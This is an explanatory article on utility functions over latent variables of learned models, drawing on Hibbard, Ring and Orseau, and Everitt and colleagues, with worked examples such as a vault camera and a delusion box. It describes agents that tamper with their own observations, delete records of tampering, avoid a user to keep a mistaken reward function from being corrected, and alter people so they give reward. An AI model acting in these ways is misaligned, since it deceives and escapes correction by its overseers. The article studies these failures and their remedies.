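# Utility functions defined over latent variables of a learned model

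## Goals about what an agent sees and goals about what it infers

A utility function over latent variables of a learned model gives an artificial agent a goal about things it cannot observe. Many ordinary goals are of this sort. A hospital wants its patients to be healthy, but no instrument measures health directly, so doctors infer illness from measurements such as temperature and blood tests. An agent with the same goal would have to make similar inferences using a model of the world learned from its own experience, and its designers would have to state the goal in terms of variables in that model. The idea belongs to the theory of rational agents and to research on AI safety, where Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed it as a remedy for agents that tamper with their own observations.

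At each time step, the agent in this theory sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. Its history is the sequence of its actions and observations so far. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A driver who takes the motorway because it is usually faster, despite occasional jams, is doing a rough version of this calculation.

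The agent gets the probabilities from a learned model of how its environment works, which it builds from its history and uses to make predictions. Such a model usually contains latent variables, which the agent does not observe and must infer. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives the example of trees. People notice that things with bark also tend to have leaves, wood and roots, and they explain this pattern by a single hidden property, "tree-ness".

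Whether a variable is latent depends on the agent and the decision. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable as observable for an agent at a given decision if the agent has immediate access to its value at that point, and as latent otherwise. In the paper's historical example, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so the planet was latent for them. It became observable for Johann Galle in September 1846, when he turned a telescope on it and corrected the calculated position by one degree.

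An agent that can't observe a latent variable directly can still hold a posterior over it, which is the probability of each possible value given the agent's history. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example. A robot lives in a row of four squares. The third from the west is the goal, and the other three look the same as each other but different from the goal. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move blocked by the end of the row leaves the robot where it is. At first the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three plain squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities become 0.1 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square is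 0.736. Since the plain squares look identical, the robot could only reach this estimate by combining its observations with its past actions and a model of how the corridor works.

### What a utility function can take as input

A utility function can be defined over the agent's observations, the variables of its learned model, or the actual state of the world. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the difference between the first two by contrasting wanting one's spouse to look happy, which is a goal about observations, with wanting the spouse to be happy, which is a goal about a latent variable.

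Goals about observations are the easier kind to build. The standard example is a reward signal, a number that arrives as part of each observation. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an agent that should put an apricot on a plate and a person who presses a reward button when they see one there. This works as long as a real apricot is the only thing that leads to a press. A more capable agent can instead make a fake apricot, take control of the button, or change the link between the button and its own input. Yudkowsky argues that adding a signal that reports tampering only postpones the problem, because an agent whose range of action keeps growing will eventually be able to interfere with that signal too.

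Defining utility over the whole history, including the agent's actions, does not help much either. The post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* explains that designers could use such a function to penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties. (AIXI is an idealised agent, defined by Marcus Hutter, that considers every computable environment consistent with its history.) The post instead proposes making utility a function of the program that the world runs on. The agent does not know which program is the true one, so the formula sums over every program that fits the history and gives shorter programs more weight. Those programs are hypotheses in the agent's model, so the goal is not quite about the world itself.

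An agent can compute only with what is inside it, so it cannot use the actual state of the world directly. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a teacher who holds up strawberries to an AI that receives only a pattern of pixels from a webcam. More cameras would only supply more pixels. People have the same limitation. Wentworth (2020) observes in *The Pointers Problem* that someone can care about the happiness of a stranger they will never meet, without having, even in principle, the data to settle whether the stranger is happy. Human values also can't take a complete physical description of the world as their input, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

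The utility function takes the value of the latent variable as its input (the spouse is happy or is not), and the agent's posterior only weights the possible values. Kaelbling and colleagues raise the worry that an agent using their method "appears to be rewarded for merely believing" that it is in a good state. They answer that if the agent's model of its environment and sensors is correct, the posterior gives the true probabilities, so the expected utility computed from it is the true expected utility.

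That answer depends on Kaelbling and colleagues' assumption that the model is complete and correct, and a learned model may be neither. In an example from Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), an agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. A latent variable may also correspond to nothing outside the model. Wentworth and Lorell imagine an agent whose model is of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and whose goal is to have many "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. Its actual inputs come from a light sensor in an office, so its predictions would mostly be wrong, but its goal would still be well defined inside its model.

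### The diamond in the vault

An example shows how much the two goals can differ. An agent must keep a diamond in a vault, and a camera films the place where the diamond lies. The setting is adapted from a report on eliciting latent knowledge by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In Ryan Beck's summary of that report, an AI operates a "SmartVault" using a video feed. The numbers below are illustrative.

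The agent can either guard the vault or paste a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. If it guards the vault, the diamond stays with probability 0.9, and the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99 if the diamond is there and 0.01 if it is gone. If it pastes the photograph, the camera always shows a diamond, but the real one is unguarded and stays with probability 0.5.

Suppose utility is 1 when the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. Guarding gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and the photograph gives 1, so the agent covers the lens. If utility is instead 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise, guarding gives 0.9 and the photograph gives 0.5, so the agent guards. Both agents have the same model and the same skill at planning, and neither is mistaken about the facts.

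| | Guard the vault | Paste a photograph over the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, if the goal is about the image | 0.892 | 1 |
| Expected utility, if the goal is about the diamond | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Posterior that the diamond is there, after an image of it | about 0.999 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. After guarding, the camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there and the camera works (0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891) or because the diamond is gone and the camera errs (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). Dividing 0.891 by the total of 0.892 gives a posterior of about 0.999. An image of an empty vault would lower the posterior to about 0.083 rather than zero, because the camera may have erred. With the photograph in front of the camera, the image shows a diamond whether or not the diamond remains, so it carries no information and the posterior stays at 0.5.

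The agent sees the same picture in both cases but draws different conclusions, because its history also includes its action. An agent that ignored its own action and trusted the camera as usual would arrive at 0.99 with the photograph in place. The same reasoning applies when an instrument is faulty but nobody has tampered with it. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that answers questions about the weather and learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the agent's utility depends on the actual wind, it stops repeating the reading and answers from its prior probability for wind or from the other measurements.

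### The delusion box

The photograph is a simple example of what Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its inputs from the environment. They divide the environment into an inner part, which produces observations, and the box, which applies some function to each observation before passing it on. The agent's action also has two parts, one that goes to the inner environment and one that is a program for the box. The initial program leaves every observation unchanged.

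The main case is a reinforcement-learning agent whose utility is the reward, between 0 and 1, contained in each observation. If the environment contains a delusion box, the agent can program it to deliver a reward of 1 forever. Whether the agent does so depends on P(DB), the probability it assigns to the environment containing such a box. The agent's expected reward without using the box is r̄.

Trying the box is worth at least P(DB), since it pays 1 if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it does not. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1. The final term is generous to honest behaviour, because it grants the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P(DB) is greater than P(DB) × r̄ + 1 − P(DB), which rearranges to

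P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

In the vault r̄ is 0.892, and the threshold is 1/1.108, or about 0.90. The threshold is lower for an agent that does worse by honest means. At r̄ = 0.5 it is two thirds. These thresholds are upper bounds, and the agent may switch at a lower probability. Suppose that if the photograph fails to stick, the camera films an unguarded vault and shows a diamond half the time. The photograph is then the better bet at any probability above about 0.78. Hibbard points out that the agent can raise P(DB) as close to 1 as it needs by exploring.

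The argument also applies to agents that don't seek reward. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gains utility when its observations show success, and each step of delay halves that utility. It programs the box to produce the shortest run of observations that counts as success. If succeeding without the box takes three steps longer, a one-in-eight chance that the box exists is enough to make the agent pursue it. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility by predicting its next input, uses the box to feed itself a sequence it can predict. Both agents stop observing the world when they do this, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can fake the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact.

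The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations it cannot predict. The agent can learn nothing about the inner environment from the box, so it has no lasting use for it. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, and that people will want agents with many different goals. An agent that seeks only knowledge, for example, has no particular reason to keep a diamond in a vault.

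Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" with "arguments" and do not claim the rigour of theorems, but the argument about the reward-maximiser is short enough to check by hand. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents modelled on AIXI, implements this case on a grid with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can replace its reward with the largest number feasible in the program, roughly 10<sup>16</sup>, which is far more than it could earn by following the rules.

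Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after rats in a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner that pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves the word for interference with the measurement of reward, and treats it as one kind of reward hacking. Reward hacking also includes cases where the measurement works as designed but measures a poor proxy for what the designer intended. A goal about the diamond removes the agent's motive to cover the lens, but it doesn't help if the designer chose the wrong goal.

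### Writing the goal before the model exists

A designer can write a goal about the camera image before the agent has learned a model, because the camera's signal arrives through the same channel whatever model the agent learns. Wentworth and Lorell note that this ties the model's observation variables to the agent's actual inputs. Latent variables have no such fixed connection. The vault example had a variable for the presence of the diamond only because the example came with its model already written.

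A learned model might represent the diamond as a lasting object or as an arrangement of carbon atoms, or it might have no variable for the diamond until the agent has seen much more of the vault. Accurate prediction does not determine which variables a model contains. Wentworth and Lorell point out that one agent can explain the rolls of a loaded die by an unknown bias while another treats the rolls as correlated in complicated ways, and the two will make identical predictions. A goal stated in terms of the bias would refer to nothing in the second agent's model.

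The difficulty, as Hibbard writes, is that the model is "unknown at the time the agent is defined". Take a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. When the designer writes it, the agent has no variable for John Smith or his health. It can learn these variables only from later observations, and it may never do so. The utility function must therefore include a specification, a description to match against the model once the agent has learned it. If the description of the diamond matches nothing in the model, the agent has no working goal. If it matches the variable for the camera image, the agent has a reason to cover the lens again.

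## Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard deals with the unknown model by calculating utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history to choose a model of its environment, then computes utility from the variables inside that model. The designer writes the rules for both steps at the start.

### Choosing the model

A model in this construction is a program, q, that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The program may make random choices and have internal variables that never appear in its output. Hibbard mainly considers two standard kinds of model. A Markov decision process has a set of states and a table of probabilities for moving from one to another after each action. A dynamic Bayesian network has several variables, each with a rule that gives its new value from the values of other variables.

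The agent compares programs by how well they account for its history, h. For a program q, P(h | q) is the probability that q, given the actions in h, produces the observations in h. In Hibbard's simplest case, q ignores the agent's actions and at each step outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1, then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

Fit to the history is not enough by itself. A program that simply lists the past observations fits them perfectly, but it gives the agent no help with the future. Hibbard therefore multiplies P(h | q) by a prior probability of 2<sup>−|q|</sup>, where |q| is the length of the program in bits, and the agent's model is the program with the highest product:

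λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) × 2<sup>−|q|</sup>

By Bayes' rule, the product is proportional to the probability of q given h, so λ(h) is the single most probable program. Each extra bit of program length halves the prior, so the agent chooses a program ten bits longer than its rival only if the longer program makes the history more than 1,024 times as probable as the rival does.

The calculation takes more work when a program has internal states, because different sequences of states can lead to the same observations. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, works through a program with two states, labeled X and Y in the table below. The program starts in X, and the agent observes 1, 0 and 1. Only two sequences of states could have produced these observations.

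| Sequence of states | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X, X, Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.107 |
| X, Y, X, Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.893 |

The two products add up to 0.224, which is P(h | q). Dividing each product by this total gives the last column, the probability of each sequence given what the agent has observed.

### From the model to a utility

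That last column is the posterior the second step needs. An internal history, z, is one complete sequence of values for the model's internal variables, and P(z | h, q) is its probability given the agent's history and its model. The function u<sub>q</sub>(h, z) gives a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of the agent's history with an internal history. The subscript is there because the function refers to variables of this particular program. The utility of h is the average of these numbers, weighted by the posterior:

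u(h) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | h, q) × u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)

Suppose the goal is for the two-state program to be in Y after its first step. Then u<sub>q</sub> is 0 for the sequence X, X, X, Y and 1 for the sequence X, Y, X, Y, and u(h) is 0.893.

Often u<sub>q</sub> depends on only one true-or-false variable, s, at one time step. All the internal histories in which s is true then have the same utility, as do all those in which it is false, and the sum shrinks to two terms:

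u(h) = P(s true | h, q) × u<sub>q</sub>(h, s true) + P(s false | h, q) × u<sub>q</sub>(h, s false)

In the vault example, s is whether the diamond is present, and u(h) is the posterior probability that it is. If the agent guards the vault, averaging this posterior over the two possible camera images gives 0.9, the same expected utility as before.

To choose an action, the agent computes the expected value of u over the histories that could follow it, giving less weight to later time steps. Hibbard states explicitly in the 2015 book that the agent learns the model from its actual history and then uses that same model to evaluate every imagined continuation.

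### What the designer must know, and when the goal takes effect

Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment. If the designer knows it completely, as in chess, the model can be part of the agent from the first step, and the goal can refer directly to the model's variables. If the designer knows nothing, a model-based utility function is impossible, because the designer has nothing to describe in the goal. The physical world falls between these cases. It is too complex to program in advance, but a designer knows that it contains people, companies and crops, and can describe them.

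Only this middle case needs a specification. Hibbard allows the specification to take almost any form, including text, images, sounds and tables of numbers. A specification of a person might combine a name and address with photographs. He assumes that the agent includes an algorithm that can match such a description to a structure in the model, but does not work out how the algorithm would do this.

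Hibbard argues that even a reward signal requires prior knowledge, because a designer who can rely on the signal to specify accurately what the agent should do already knows something significant about the environment. A goal about observations has the same problem as a goal about the model, since someone who knows nothing about the environment can't tell which observations would be good.

The agent can't pursue its real goal until it has learned a model. Up to some time step M, it instead follows a training utility function that encourages actions that help it learn. Hibbard suggests in the book that this could be the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. After step M, the agent matches the specification to its model and switches to its mature utility function, the u(h) defined above.

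A designer with experience of similar environments might choose M in advance. Otherwise the agent can set M itself by checking how accurately its model predicts. In practice learning would have to continue after the switch, so Hibbard proposes mixing the two utility functions or alternating between them. His follow-up paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, has the agent learn a new model periodically, perhaps at every time step, and the specification must be matched again to each new model.

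### A variable the agent never sees

Hibbard's first example is small enough to follow in full. The environment has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is true (1) or false (0). At every time step they change as follows:

- s becomes 1 if exactly one of r and v was 1 at the previous step, and 0 otherwise. This rule (called "exclusive or", or xor) holds with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 s takes the opposite value.
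- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent has two observation variables, o and p. Normally o shows s and p shows v, and nothing shows r. The agent's action has four parts. The first, a, is a guess and has no effect on anything else. The second, b, turns on a delusion box. While b is true, o and p show the values the agent has chosen for the other two parts, c and d. No action affects s, r or v.

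As long as no random flip occurs, the environment repeats a cycle of seven steps. (The exception is when all three variables are 0, in which case they stay at 0 until a flip.)

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (visible through o) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (never visible) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (visible through p) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

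During training the agent sees only the top and bottom rows, and their current values don't determine what comes next. At step 1 the agent sees 1 and 0, followed by 0 and 0. At step 4 it sees 1 and 0 again, but 1 and 1 follow. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce a fixed cycle of seven steps on their own.

The agent can also find out that the cycle does not depend on its observations. If it turns on the delusion box for a few steps and then turns it off, o and p usually resume the cycle at the point they would have reached if the box had stayed off. The environment must therefore contain one variable underlying o, another underlying p, and at least one more that the agent has never observed.

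Many sets of rules with three variables are possible, and the agent needs the shortest one that fits. Hibbard wrote a program to test all 1,458 candidates that combine one two-input operation ("and", "or" or "xor") with two rules that copy a value. Only the true rules and an equivalent version with the two inputs of xor swapped reproduced the cycle.

The random flips can lead the agent to learn the wrong rules. It may see flips slightly more or less often than 1 step in 100, or the flips may happen to coincide with one of its own actions, so that it learns a connection that does not exist. Hibbard argues, but does not claim to prove, that after a long training period the agent is very likely to learn the true rules, including the 0.99 probability of no flip.

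The designer wrote the goal at the start, without having seen any of this. The goal is that the agent's guess, a, should match "the environment variable that is not observed in observation variables o or p". The utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. After step M, the agent searches its model for variables that fit the description and finds only r. Its utility is now the posterior probability that its guess about r is right. If it thinks r is true with probability 0.7, it should set a to true, and u(h) is 0.7.

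#### The price of blinding itself

Since r is the previous value of s, an agent that saw s one step ago knows r for certain and has an expected utility of 1. (Hibbard's 2015 book puts the accuracy of this agent at 0.99, but the equations give 1.)

If the agent turns on the delusion box for one step, it misses the value of s. It can still predict that value from its earlier observations using the xor rule, and the prediction is right unless there was a flip, so its expected utility at the next step is 0.99. If it then turns the box off, it sees s again and its expected utility returns to 1.

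The agent's guesses become less reliable the longer it is blind, because it has to base predictions on earlier predictions. A guess is wrong if an odd number of the flips that affect it have occurred. If there are k steps at which a flip would affect the guess, the probability that it is right is ½ × (1 + 0.98<sup>k</sup>). Following the rules through the cycle shows that k grows by four for every seven blind steps.

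| Blind steps in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 70 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the next step | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.723 | 0.509 |

An agent that stays blind ends up guessing at random, with an expected utility close to 0.5. The values it writes into o and p do not raise its utility, because they do not change r. Hibbard proves that an agent with this model and this utility function will not turn on the box. In a version without the random flips, an agent that had already worked out the cycle would lose nothing by going blind.

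A goal about the observation gives the opposite result in the same environment. Suppose utility is 1 whenever o is true. Over a long period, s is true half the time, so an agent that leaves the box off averages 0.5, while an agent that turns it on and sets c to true gets 1 at every step.

### A variable the agent sees but has to predict

The goal in Hibbard's first example concerns something the agent never observes. The second example removes that feature, in case the first works only because of it. The agent has a single observation variable, o, which normally shows an environment variable, s. Two other variables act as a counter, and s takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. When b is true, o instead shows a value the agent chooses.

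The agent discovers the difference between o and s by experimenting with the box. When it changes o for a step or two and then turns the box off, o returns to its earlier value, so something other than o must have stored that value. Utility is 1 when the agent's previous guess, a, equals "the environment variable that is observed", and this description binds to s.

On three steps out of four s keeps its value and the agent can predict it with certainty. On the fourth it has an even chance. Its average utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it can't follow s at all and the average falls to 0.5. (The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent knows the current value of s when it chooses a. In Hibbard's general framework the action comes before the observation at each step, so the agent would have to predict two steps ahead and would average 0.75. That is still well above 0.5.)

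The result depends on defining the goal in terms of s rather than o. If the agent's guess had to match o, the agent could turn on the box and write its guess into o one step later, getting a utility of 1 every time.

Hibbard says that these are examples, not a proof that some broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. Both environments are also very simple in that the agent can't influence the variable it cares about. It can increase its utility only by making better guesses, and blinding itself can only make them worse. An agent that guards a diamond, by contrast, can affect the diamond as well as observe it. The choice of variable also matters. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a utility function over states of the world that directly favours delusion, because the state includes the delusion and the reward it produces.

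### One model or a mixture of models

Hibbard's agent acts only on its most probable model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as planning with a mixture of all its hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability.

A single model is attractive mainly because a computer can find it. Hibbard proves that u(h) is finitely computable if the model is a Markov decision process or a dynamic Bayesian network, the agent can find it (or an approximation to it) in finite time, and the matching algorithm always stops, even when it finds no match. The sum over internal histories then has finitely many terms. When he wrote the paper, Hibbard knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find the most probable program, and he suggested limiting the search to programs below a certain length.

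Hibbard closed this gap in the follow-up paper. A program that just lists the past observations fits them perfectly, so its score equals its prior. If that program is n bits long, any longer program has a lower prior and scores lower even if it also fits perfectly. The agent therefore needs to test only the finitely many programs of up to n bits. The search is still infeasible in practice, because a list of 100 yes-or-no observations takes at least 100 bits, and there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of that length.

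A mixture adds up infinitely many programs, so no computer can calculate it exactly in finite time, though Hibbard points out that a computer can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. The mixture learns faster than the single most probable model, at least in the worst case. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) compares the two methods for predicting a sequence of symbols. If the true model is among the candidates and has prior probability w, the total expected squared error over all time is at most ln(1/w) for the mixture and at most 21/w for the single most probable model.

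For a true model with a prior of 2<sup>−20</sup>, these limits are about 14 and about 22 million. Both are finite, so both methods converge on the right predictions. Poland and Hutter also show that the second limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor, although in one of their examples the error is spread so thinly over time that they consider it tolerable. Hibbard's claim that agents using a single model are "as optimal" as those using a mixture in finite environments is therefore safest to read as a claim about the long run. Poland and Hutter's results cover only prediction, and an agent that also acts may make a serious mistake before its model improves.

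The vault example shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent can move the diamond to a new vault, where it is certain to stay if the lock works and to vanish if the lock is faulty. The agent has two models, one with a working lock (posterior 0.6) and one with a faulty lock (posterior 0.4). In both models, guarding the diamond where it is keeps it safe with probability 0.9. If the agent uses only the more probable model, it moves the diamond, because that model gives the new vault a probability of 1 of keeping it safe. Using both models lowers that probability to 0.6, so the agent leaves the diamond where it is. A single program could represent the same uncertainty by treating the lock as a random variable, but the agent will have such a program only if it has the highest score.

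For a utility function over latent variables, a mixture has a further cost. The formula needs a second sum, over programs:

u(h) = Σ<sub>q</sub> P(q | h) × Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | h, q) × u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)

Each program has its own variables and needs its own u<sub>q</sub>, so the agent has to match the specification to every program in the mixture separately. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* reports that Hibbard thought his argument against self-delusion also held for mixtures, but his two examples each use a single model and a single binding.

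Goals about the history of actions and observations don't have this problem, because all the programs in the mixture share the same actions and observations, so one utility function works for every program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over this history. They prove that a best policy exists as long as the utility function is continuous, which roughly means events far enough in the future make little difference to it. However, such a function can't refer to a program's internal variables, so it can't directly express a goal about r.

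Hibbard's first example shows how binding a goal in several models can go wrong. Replacing r in the true rules with a variable that always has the opposite value, and adding negations to compensate, produces a new program that makes exactly the same predictions. The new program also has exactly one variable that the agent never observes, so the specification binds to that variable. Under this binding, the agent meets the goal by guessing the opposite of r.

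In a mixture, both programs would influence the agent's guess, in opposite directions. If the negations add ten bits, the second program has about a thousandth of the weight of the first. That ratio never changes, because no observation can favour one program over the other. An agent that uses a single model avoids the conflict by keeping the shorter program. In this example the shorter program has the variable the designer meant, but the formula for λ(h) does not ensure that in general.

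## What an agent with such a goal has reason to do

The agents in Hibbard's two examples leave the delusion box alone because blinding themselves would make their guesses worse. Hibbard generalises from this, arguing that an agent with a model-based utility function has to "sharpen the probabilities" of the variable in its goal to maximise utility, and must keep observing its environment to do so. This explanation is right when the goal is to guess a variable, but it needs correcting for the many goals that involve making a variable take a certain value.

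### When it pays to look

An agent that has guarded the vault might assign a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being there. If its goal is to guess correctly whether the diamond is there, it guesses "yes" and has an expected utility of 0.9. Looking into the vault before guessing raises this to 1, because the agent can match its guess to what it sees.

If the goal is for the diamond to be there, looking does nothing by itself to achieve it. The posterior rises to 1 with probability 0.9 and falls to 0 with probability 0.1, so on average it stays at 0.9. The imperfect camera's two possible images also leave the average at 0.9. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can expect to become more certain, but it can't expect its probabilities to move in the direction it prefers.

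Looking is useful if the agent can act on what it sees. Suppose an alarm recovers a missing diamond with probability 0.8, and using it lowers utility by 0.1. Without looking, the agent leaves the alarm alone, because that has an expected utility of 0.9, while sounding it just in case has an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.88. If the agent can look, it sounds the alarm only when the diamond is gone, and its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.97.

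| Goal | Best value without looking | Value with a perfect look |
|---|---|---|
| Guess whether the diamond is there | 0.9 | 1 |
| The diamond is there (no alarm) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The diamond is there (with an alarm) | 0.9 | 0.97 |

With the alarm available, the agent would give up as much as 0.07 in utility for a perfect look, and about 0.068 for the imperfect camera. The alarm is only worth sounding if the probability that the diamond is there is below 0.875, so an observation that could only move the probability to 0.88 or 0.95 would never change what the agent does and would be worth nothing.

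Hibbard allows one exception to the general explanation, for environments without randomness, and adds in the 2015 book that the real universe is random. The exception doesn't cover the vault, where chance plays a large part, yet the agent without an alarm still gains nothing by looking. If switching off the camera saved a little electricity, and electricity counted in its utility, it would switch the camera off. It has no reason to fake the image, but its designers can't rely on it to keep watching. A version of the explanation in the same book fits this case better. Hibbard argues there that an agent that observes less will predict less well and therefore choose worse actions, which is true whenever the agent has a choice that depends on the prediction.

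Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give the general rule in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If every path from an observation to the agent's utility passes through one of the agent's later actions, the only reason the agent can have to influence the observation is to make it more informative. The camera image affects the diamond only through the agent's decision about the alarm, so the rule applies. If the goal is instead about the image, an arrow runs directly from the image to the utility, and the agent may have a reason to fake the image.

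### Today's model or tomorrow's

The average posterior stayed at 0.9 because the agent used the same model to predict its observations and to interpret them. A learning agent's model will change, so it could judge a possible future by the model it has now or by the model it would have in that future. The two can favour different actions.

Suppose the agent can paste the photograph over the lens and then delete this action from its records before it learns its next model. The next model would treat the picture as an ordinary camera image and assign a probability of 0.99 to the diamond being in the vault. The current model accounts for the photograph and assigns 0.5, since the diamond would be unguarded. If the agent guards the vault instead, both models assign 0.9. The agent therefore guards the vault if it judges the future by its current model. If it uses its next model, it pastes the photograph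 and deletes the record, deluding itself even though its goal is about a latent variable.

Hibbard's agent is of the first kind. It learned its model from the history before its choice, so no action it chooses can change the model it judges by.

#### Keeping the goal it has

Hibbard's 2012 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can rewrite its own program will not give itself an easier goal. At each step the agent chooses both an action and the program that will make its next choice, and it rates each pair by its present utility function. A program with an easier goal would neglect the present one, so it would get a low rating. No replacement can get a strictly higher rating than the present program, because the present program already selects the best pair at every later step.

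The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future by a constant factor per step, that nothing in the environment can read or change its program, and that it changes its program only for a strict improvement. The second assumption could easily fail. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal others can read may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The proof doesn't require the goal to be about a latent variable. A reward-maximiser also keeps its goal, and keeps using the delusion box to achieve it.

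The agent can still improve its model under Hibbard's result. According to the paper, it has to learn a better model by looking back over its history, because it can't evaluate one by looking forward with its old model.

A new model can also change the goal. In the later book, Hibbard observes that a utility function computed from a learned model only approximates what the designers intended, because the agent has limited experience and computing power. The agent's definition should therefore include updates to its utility function. But an agent that maximises its present, approximate utility function may calculate that it would do better by removing those updates. Suppose its first model has a single variable that covers both diamonds and glass copies. If the agent foresees that a better model will exclude the copies, that change is a loss under its present utility function.

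*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies one case of this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Hibbard prefers to call the problem an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition, because it also arises in other ways. For example, an agent that maximises utility under constraints has a reason to remove the constraints.

#### A game with rocks and diamonds

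Everitt and colleagues show why this matters with a small grid game. The agent is supposed to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function (the rule that turns the state of the game into a reward) at first wrongly rewards it for rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward function, and stepping on two special tiles lets the agent change the rewards itself.

An agent that maximises whatever reward it will later receive uses the tiles to make both objects give reward, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to use the tiles. But if it foresees that a correction from the user would change its later actions, it protects its mistaken goal by avoiding the user and continuing to gather rocks.

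Everitt and colleagues' remedy is an agent that judges the future by its present reward function and plans as if that function would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so the user corrects it along the way and it gathers diamonds. The idea comes from earlier work on agents that people can safely interrupt. But because the agent plans on a false assumption, it may have to undo its own work, such as removing rocks it has just pushed into the goal area. The agent also does nothing to protect a correct reward function from accidents.

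Replacing an agent's learned model can change what its reward function rewards. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while the next has the states in the opposite order and represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads these numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model or adjust its reward function to match the new one. An agent that plans as if its present model will stay in use has no reason to do either.

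#### Goals about what people value

Hibbard's first remedy for resistance to updates is to give the agent its goal later. A first agent never acts and only learns a model, by watching many separate helper programs that each talk to one person. When the model is good enough, the designers hand it to a second agent that acts. This gives the second agent a more accurate utility function at the start, but it doesn't deal with later updates.

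Later updates matter because Hibbard wants the second agent to serve human values, which change. The agent would use its model to simulate people and have them rate possible futures. If the people living in each simulated future rate it, the agent can increase its utility by altering them. The book illustrates this with a machine that operates on a man's brain so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him. If only today's people rate the futures, the agent gains nothing by altering people, but it will never follow a legitimate change in their values.

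In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) tries to avoid this dilemma. The people who exist just before each action rate what follows it. The agent then checks whether people living after the action would rate the same events more highly. If they would, the action may have made people easier to please, and the agent assigns it a value of 0. Hibbard offers three versions of the test, which forbid an increase at any later step, an increase on average, or an upward trend.

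The agent learns from these past scores which future actions to avoid, so the safeguard depends on how well the agent generalises. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would always generalise correctly and suggests estimating the probability instead. The test is also imprecise, and in its strictest form it would give a value of 0 to teaching someone to enjoy music.

### When the agent must learn its utility function

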